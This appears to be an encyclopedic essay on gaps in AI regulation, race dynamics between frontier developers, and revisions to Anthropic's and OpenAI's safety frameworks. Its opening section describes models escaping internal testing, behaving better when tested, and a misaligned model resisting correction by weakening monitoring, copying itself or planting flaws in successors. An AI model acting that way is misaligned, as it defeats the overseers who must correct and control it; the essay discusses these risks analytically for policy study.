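# Gaps in AI regulation and the effect of profit on safety planning

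## What regulation would have to control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell access to their models, compete for customers and investors, and decide largely for themselves which tests to run, what safeguards and monitoring to install, and what findings would make them stop. Safety planning means making these decisions in advance. Governments have begun to write rules for safety planning, which as of December 2026 include the European Union's AI Act, transparency laws in California and New York, and a White House accord.

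AI differs from most things that governments regulate in two ways. Some of the people who build it think it could lead to human extinction, and much of the danger they describe would arise before any customer used the product.

### One model, from research to release

AI companies begin developing a model by testing designs, training methods and data on a small scale, then choose what to build at full size. AI models now do part of this research, which is why people worry about recursive self-improvement. The worry is that AI models will build more capable AI models, which will then do the same, until the people in charge no longer understand the models they have. Outsiders may not know how far this has gone, because companies treat research plans as trade secrets. Outsiders usually learn of a new method only when the company publishes it, if it ever does.

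Training then runs the chosen design over huge quantities of data, for weeks or months, in a data centre. Many laws set thresholds based on training compute, the number of calculations in this stage, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers can easily count compute in advance, but they find out only after training what the model can do and what it has learned to pursue. Suppliers of chips and electricity can tell that a big run is under way without knowing what comes of it. The finished model is a very large file of numbers, which a thief could copy. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for models that used more compute than any before them. A commentary in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, called this a first step and argued that governments must govern how companies develop such models as well as how people use them. President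 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers next test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into networks, and for signs of deception. A test can miss an ability, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. The model can also escape during testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts how models from two developers escaped internal testing in 2026 and hacked companies. Outside evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, sometimes take part in testing, but this can depend on the company's consent. In September 2026 the radio station Gaydio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute before release.

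By then, the company may already be using the model internally. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without releasing it. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps to build its successor, perhaps with access to company systthat no customer's copy would have. A model with the wrong aims could resist correction by weakening the software that monitors it, copying itself elsewhere or planting a flaw in the next model. Only employees are in a position to notice, so everyone else depends on what they say or on a law that requires the company to report. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) cites employees' access to models the public has not seen as a reason to take their warnings seriously.

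Release makes the model available to customers or, if it is open-weight, to anyone who downloads the file. Criminals can then misuse it, and no company can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Journalists, academics and regulators can also examine the model for the first time, so outsiders learn most about it after their best chances to prevent harm have passed. A rule that applied only from the point of sale might catch misuse by customers, but it would miss a model that had escaped oversight six months earlier.

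### How large the danger is

Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes loss of control as one of two broad routes to catastrophe. The other is people deliberately turning powerful AI into a weapon.

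The argument for taking loss of control seriously starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers give a system a goal, and it meets the wording but misses the point. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes an agent trained to score points in a racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. This does little harm in a game, but the same failure could be dangerous in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to resist correction even if nobody had built hostility into it, and it might well succeed. Getting a system to pursue what its developers intend is called the alignment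 problem.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that senior employees are generally more worried than others. Common Dreams reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, a qualification missing from much of the uproar, and that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which is coming faster than Anthropic had thought.

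Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has changed his mind about AI risk, which is perhaps more telling than any percentage. He long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

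Other estimates vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly". The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, the median answer was 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, though people who choose that field are not a neutral sample.

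Some of these probabilities are for extinction, others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and they cover different periods. Nobody has a record of past cases to base them on, and Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". They are therefore too uncertain for precise calculations. For a regulator, though, the exact figure matters less than Axios's comparison with a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten or even a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe from any of those.

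One of several objections is that the danger is remote. The 2025 Brookings commentary accepts that the alignment problem is real and that developers must eventually deal with it, but ranks it below more urgent harms. It argued that progress from larger training runs had stalled and that AI agents were nowhere near able to do AI research, even at a technician's level. Neither premise has held up well. By September 2026, Axios was describing great leaps within a single year in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A better-supported reason for calm is the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. That is close to Hubinger's own view of present models, but it does not settle what later models could do.

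Critics also complain that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) warns that people who believe it blindly will miss real risks such as economic and social upheaval. An editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, says companies such as Anthropic spread gloom to promote their models and to shape rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. A reporter in a broadcast carried by TPT, a public television station, answered that Coxon had left the company and so had nothing obvious to gain. That answer does not apply to Hubinger and Marks, who spoke as employees weeks before a planned share sale that could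 value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Still, a motive to exaggerate is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

Some who accept the danger think regulation is the wrong remedy. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, argued that control by a global regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and that bans or pauses would be futile because many nations would not go along. It preferred continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. Its objection is about enforcement across borders, so it applies less to a national rule requiring companies to report accidents. Trump, by contrast, says he has no concerns about extinction, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

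Brookings has published a range of views. In contrast to the 2025 commentary, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, stresses in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. He makes a related objection to the White House accord in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that it leaves the companies free to define their own oversight. His concern about who decides how AI companies are overseen does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk.

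### Why a company plans too little for safety

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who made it. The usual example is a factory that saves money by letting its waste run into a river. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, applies the idea to AI, arguing that the organisations that build it have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards because they do not bear the costs of harms spread across society.

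Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion could delay a model for more tests. The delay would cost it $1 billion in sales and lower the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The world would benefit, since the tests would avert an expected loss of $20 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the tests would save it at most a thousandth of $500 billion, or $500 million, which is less than the delay would cost. It would therefore skip the tests, even if nobody in the company was malicious or misjudged the risk.

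Extinction is the extreme case of this problem. Shareholders would die too, but they would be a tiny fraction of the dead, while the gains from speed go largely to them. No court would remain to award damages, which removes the threat that makes most companies careful.

The example leaves some things out. A company that causes a smaller accident loses customers and may face lawsuits, so it has a selfish reason to prevent harms that people can trace to it. Many staff also care about the outcome for its own sake. Delay can also harm the public, for example by holding back a useful medicine. But the pressure to move fast grows when rivals are close. Coxon's post, as TheWrap quotes it, describes Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. On that reasoning, even a company that fully understands the danger keeps going.

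### What would count as adequate

A 2026 study tried to measure how well existing rules cover the risks of AI. It scored 21 governance instruments, including laws, international declarations and companies' own frameworks, against 29 kinds of risk in eight groups. An instrument scored 0 if it left the risk out, 1 if it mentioned the risk, 2 if it had some provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also had means of enforcement. The average score over all 609 pairings was 0.64. Only 2% of pairings scored 3, nearly all of them in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

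More surprisingly, two companies' safety frameworks scored higher than the AI Act on the group of risks that includes loss of control. These frameworks list the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's both averaged 2.3, while the AI Act averaged 1.3. The most detailed provisions were voluntary commitments, which no law obliges a company to keep. On economic risks, which stem partly from the companies' own size, the same two frameworks scored 0.3 and zero.

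One person gave all these scores, so it is unknown how closely a second reader would have agreed, although the author published the scores and supporting excerpts for others to check. The average also weights every risk equally, and a declaration loses points for lacking penalties it was never meant to have. A step from silence to a passing reference counts as much as a step from a provision to an enforceable one. The comparison is fair evidence that enforcement is rare, but it is weak evidence about how safe anyone is because the scores describe texts, and a high score does not show that any company behaved differently.

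Better measurement would need a standard, but "adequate regulation" of AI has no agreed definition. Most indices count laws and strategies. Scholars of regulation prefer to measure the problem a rule is meant to solve, which works for road deaths but not for an event that must never happen even once. Bank regulators handled a similar difficulty by translating "banks should be safe" into amounts of capital that an auditor can check. AI has no equivalent, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on which to base one. The paper lists how much risk to accept as an open problem. It also found that developers' safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

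In place of a definition, the sections that follow put five questions to every rule and proposal. Older industries have an answer to each.

1. Does the rule cover work before release? In the United States a company must apply to the medicines regulator before it first gives an experimental drug to people, usually years before any sale.
2. Does the government learn of trouble in time to act? The operator of a US nuclear plant must notify the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency.
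3. Does the rule say how much risk is too much? For large airliners, regulators accept a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if they expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours.
4. Does someone have the power to stop the work? The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes.
5. Does a breach cost the company more than it gains? If a drug maker's application contained a false statement of material fact, the US regulator can withdraw its approval, and the company loses all its American sales of the drug.

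## What economic models and experiments say about competition and safety

A company that bears only part of the losses from a disaster will plan too little for safety even if it has no rivals. Competition makes this worse, because a careful company may lose the market to a careless one, which may then cause the disaster anyway. Economists study such situations with game theory, a way of working out what each player should do when the result also depends on what the others do. Their models show what a race between companies depends on and what might slow it, but they cannot measure the danger from AI.

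### A race between two firms

This example was created for this reference, and its numbers are invented. Two firms race for a prize worth 100. Each chooses once whether to be careful or fast, without seeing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90% of the time. A disaster occurs only when the winner is fast, and then 20% of the time. It destroys the prize and costs each firm a further amount, L.

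If both firms are careful, each firm expects a payoff of 50. If only one is fast, it wins without a disaster 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and causes a disaster 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), so it expects 72 − 0.18L, where L is a firm's loss from a disaster. Its careful rival wins 10% of the time and suffers from the same disasters, so it expects 10 − 0.18L. If both are fast, a disaster happens 20% of the time and each firm expects 40 − 0.2L.

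| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful firm expects | 50 | 10 − 0.18L |
| A fast firm expects | 72 − 0.18L | 40 − 0.2L |

Against a careful rival, a firm does better by moving fast if 72 − 0.18L is more than 50, which means L is below about 122. Against a fast rival, it does better by moving fast if 40 − 0.2L is more than 10 − 0.18L, which means L is below 1,500. So if L is below 122, both firms move fast, although both would do better if both were careful. If L is above 1,500, both are careful. Between those values, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be careful too. That chance must be above 65% when L is 200, but only above about 23% when L is 500.

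The middle range is wide because one firm's caution lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18% when its rival is fast. It also cuts the cautious firm's own chance of winning the race from 50% to 10%.

Since a firm cannot lose more than it owns, L can be no larger than the firm's value apart from the prize. A young company whose value lies mostly in the hope of winning has little else to lose, so it may well be in the range where racing is always the better choice. In this example, a firm never gains more than 30 by racing, so a fine above 30 that was certain to be imposed would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. If the regulator caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be above 60.

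### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

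Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if this team wins, so the expected loss is the size of the cut divided by n. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), where the gain equals the loss, or full safety if μ is at least en.

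More teams can raise the danger because each team is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, while the gain from taking them stays the same. If e is 1 and μ is 2, two teams will both be perfectly safe, but three teams run a 33% risk of disaster and five run a 60% risk.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same values of e and μ, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. A team that discovers it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further, which requires a larger cut when the rival is closer.

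Both results have exceptions. Adding teams lowers the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because weak teams, which take more risks, are then less likely to win. The race can also be safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, if capability matters little and enmity between teams is low.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms can increase the danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI, because a firm expects to lose more if it is careful while others race. In the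 two-firm illustration with an L of 500, each firm expects to lose 60 if both are fast, but a careful firm with a fast rival expects to lose 80.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in only some environments. A merged company would also have more power over its customers and perhaps over its regulators, so it is too early to conclude that governments should encourage mergers.

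### What drives the race

These models show that competition can raise the danger, but not by how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the separate factors. In its model, three AI labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value, and a lab that finishes early is more likely to win it. A one-year lead over two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

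Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepted it. When the total hazard is small, one percentage point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for getting their money later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals, and this externality adds 0.50 points to the reduction it requires. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

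The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan also removes the two forces one at a time:

| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

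How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes only 39%, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so neither has a share independent of the other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and the externality accounts for the larger share.

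The sizes also depend on other uncertain assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, so the 7.5% is the value that produces that result, not a measurement of any market. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces such a race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although they did not ask about a takeoff at full speed. Delay is also useful only because safety research continues in the meantime. If the labs learned nothing during the delay, even the common rule would not slow them down.

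Gan's results on partial measures are more useful to a regulator than the exact shares. If one lab slowed to the common-rule pace by itself, its rivals would cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule's. If all three labs raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance would fall only to 54%, because they would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If they also kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord, which asks for audits but sets no limit on speed.

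Gan finds one other way to slow the labs, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the same pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Gan also considers only misaligned AI and excludes foreign rivals, so the result doesn't account for what hostile states or criminals might do with the findings.

### When rivals can hold back together

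In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Real companies watch each other and adjust, which can make restraint possible without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk may grow as the leader gets further above it.

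Suppose a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and the threshold rises at a fraction g of a firm's top speed. Racing is the only stable outcome if its hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold. Mutual racing is unstable if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by pacing itself while its rival races. Between these limits, racing and pacing are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

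The middle range resembles the one in the two-firm illustration. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make a firm race if it expects its rival to. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and firms are more patient. When capability is already far beyond the threshold, the leader never slows down, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much.

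Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits in this model, so a hazard low enough for two firms to find racing worthwhile could still be intolerable to everyone else.

The firms must also be able to see each other's progress. A company that keeps its newest model for internal use can race ahead in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. In much of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival notices quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access, and give the research group METR as an example.

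This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that keep choosing can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters the rival from speeding up. Real companies are more like these firms. Still, if two companies have no understanding with each other to protect, both could cut corners when they learn that their rival is close.

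*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models how trust between firms affects the race. Each firm can only keep going or stop for good, and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational firms almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

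AI executives describe much the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By September, Amodei was publicly urging the industry to slow down. These statements may be sincere, but they do not show that a lack of trust is the only problem. In the two-firm illustration, both firms race even when L is zero, although both would prefer mutual caution.

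### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people take part in a simplified AI race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others had run out of time or failed a comprehension test.

Each player ran a company in a race against one rival. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever had gone further then won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could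 suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The study's two main preregistered predictions were that players would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90% than with a maximum of 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The 90% and 60% groups both chose Unsafe 56% of the time, differing by 0.03 standard deviations. A group with a maximum of 10%, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, an increase of about a third of a standard deviation over the other groups that was only just statistically significant.

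This indifference to risk is striking given the payoffs. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, so racing made sense in that group, but about 7 each if it was 90%.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant when players' first-round choices are excluded, and a simpler model does not show it. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

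A rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. In the simpler model, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that people are careful only while they expect others to be. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not prove that one choice caused the next. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results don't show how the same people would have chosen alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out the externality that worries economists most.

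### Safety that customers pay for

Competition can also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Extra safety training makes mistakes rarer, and either the developer or the agency can pay for it.

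An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competing agencies therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. The developer also benefits from safety, even if nobody blames it for the mistakes, because it can charge more for a safer model. But it bargains with each customer separately and receives only part of what its work is worth to them, so it may invest too little even when its customers together would pay for more. Competition can also reduce the agencies' profits so much that they invest less in safety overall.

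Tsoy then adds regulation. If an audit holds the developer to a minimum standard, its customers may spend less on safety, but total investment does not fall. A minimum standard for the customers' own products does not lower total investment either. Fines raise it by making each mistake more expensive. All three measures reduce profits, and a very strict standard could put businesses off using AI or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. If customers have stopped investing in safety, a subsidy has an effect only if it goes to the developer. These results assume perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for any regulator.

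Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks, and the market probably does little to reduce them. A business will pay to avoid harm to itself, such as a chatbot that insults its clients or gives them false advice. It has little reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon, or to keep a developer from losing control of a model that no customer has used yet. Such a loss of control could kill the customer along with everyone else, but one customer's choice of supplier hardly changes the odds. Training that makes a model reliable for customers may also make it easier to control, though Tsoy's model does not show that it would.

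Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. Chatbot subscribers don't pay extra for this safety, because one subscriber's payment would not make the world safer. People can buy it only together, through public spending or through rules that make developers limit the danger or pay for the harm.

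### What experts think, and what the models cannot show

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study. Between rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers. The experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that leads to unsafe releases, at 3.49 out of 5. That put it level with dangerous AI capabilities at the top of a list of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before.

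Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this is not an estimate of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also note that their figures summarise experts' beliefs, not real-world frequencies. A race causes harm mostly through other risks on the list, such as cyberattacks, so the experts may have counted some disasters twice. More encouragingly, competitive dynamics was not among the five risks that the experts still put above 10% in a scenario with practical safeguards. They seem to think rules or agreements could reduce the risk.

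None of these models or experiments shows how real firms behave. A volunteer playing for £2 has no investors to satisfy, no staff who might resign and no reputation to lose. The race models treat a company as one decision-maker with one aim, and most of them make the rivals identical. Most importantly, nobody has measured the quantities that determine the outcome, such as what a disaster would cost a company, how much a month's lead is worth, or how soon a rival would notice cheating. Depending on those quantities, the same model can predict a race to disaster or stable restraint. A government therefore cannot use it to determine whether OpenAI and Anthropic need only a way to check on each other or a penalty large enough to stop them both. Better evidence would come from what companies have done when safety became expensive, including how they have rewritten their own promises.

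## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their safety promises

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework built around a promise that if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place, the company would stop until the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing competition. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had added an exception to its own framework for cases where competitors were careless.

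### The original promise

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research centre GovAI, no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic defined ascending AI Safety Levels and listed the controls each level required. For example, if tests showed that a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company needed stronger filters and tighter security before it could release the model. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. However, under a footnote dating from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

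The company had already loosened other parts of the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists and explains the changes on its website. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that its staff argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also began running full rounds of testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had rushed the work. It admitted some lapses under the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running others without basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability.

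In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its third level of security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that level to. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to relax the requirement just before it took effect, though an outside regulator might also have accepted the change.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold in its policy, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, the policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own aims and to explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the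 risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model that could double the pace of AI progress make a strong argument that even state-backed teams could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it, that no insider could either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic's own plan is to work towards that result through ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's behaviour, and published reports that at least one outsider reviews. The company wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

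Anthropic did promise to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

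These conditions do not cover the most likely case, a close race in which at least one company is careless or cannot prove that it is careful. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a lead that clearly qualifies. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

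The new version also added some safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must acknowledge when those risks are high in absolute terms. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. A revision in April let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments about competitors in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

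### How far competition was the reason

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The careful firm in the two-firm illustration is in the same position when its rival is fast. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Supporters of the original policy had hoped that governments would turn such promises into law, which would have bound rivals as well.

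Anthropic's stated reason was competition that it expected to face later, and it conceded in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". There is a case for changing the policy early, because a promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. GovAI took this view on balance, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the AI newsletter issue *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety commitments.

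Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so saying it broke its promise may be too strong. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point has committed to little.

Judged by the five questions, the RSP is strongest on work before release, because the reports also cover models that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale autonomous research. The company must publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies. Version 3.0 does not require it to alert a government. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe but does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether to proceed, and no outsider can overrule them. A breach could hurt the company's reputation, but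 the policy sets no penalty for one. Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's transparency law, SB 53, in separate documents.

### OpenAI's exception for careless competitors

OpenAI once proposed a very different response to competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the company's charter, in which OpenAI expressed concern about a race that leaves no time for precautions. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it.

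The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

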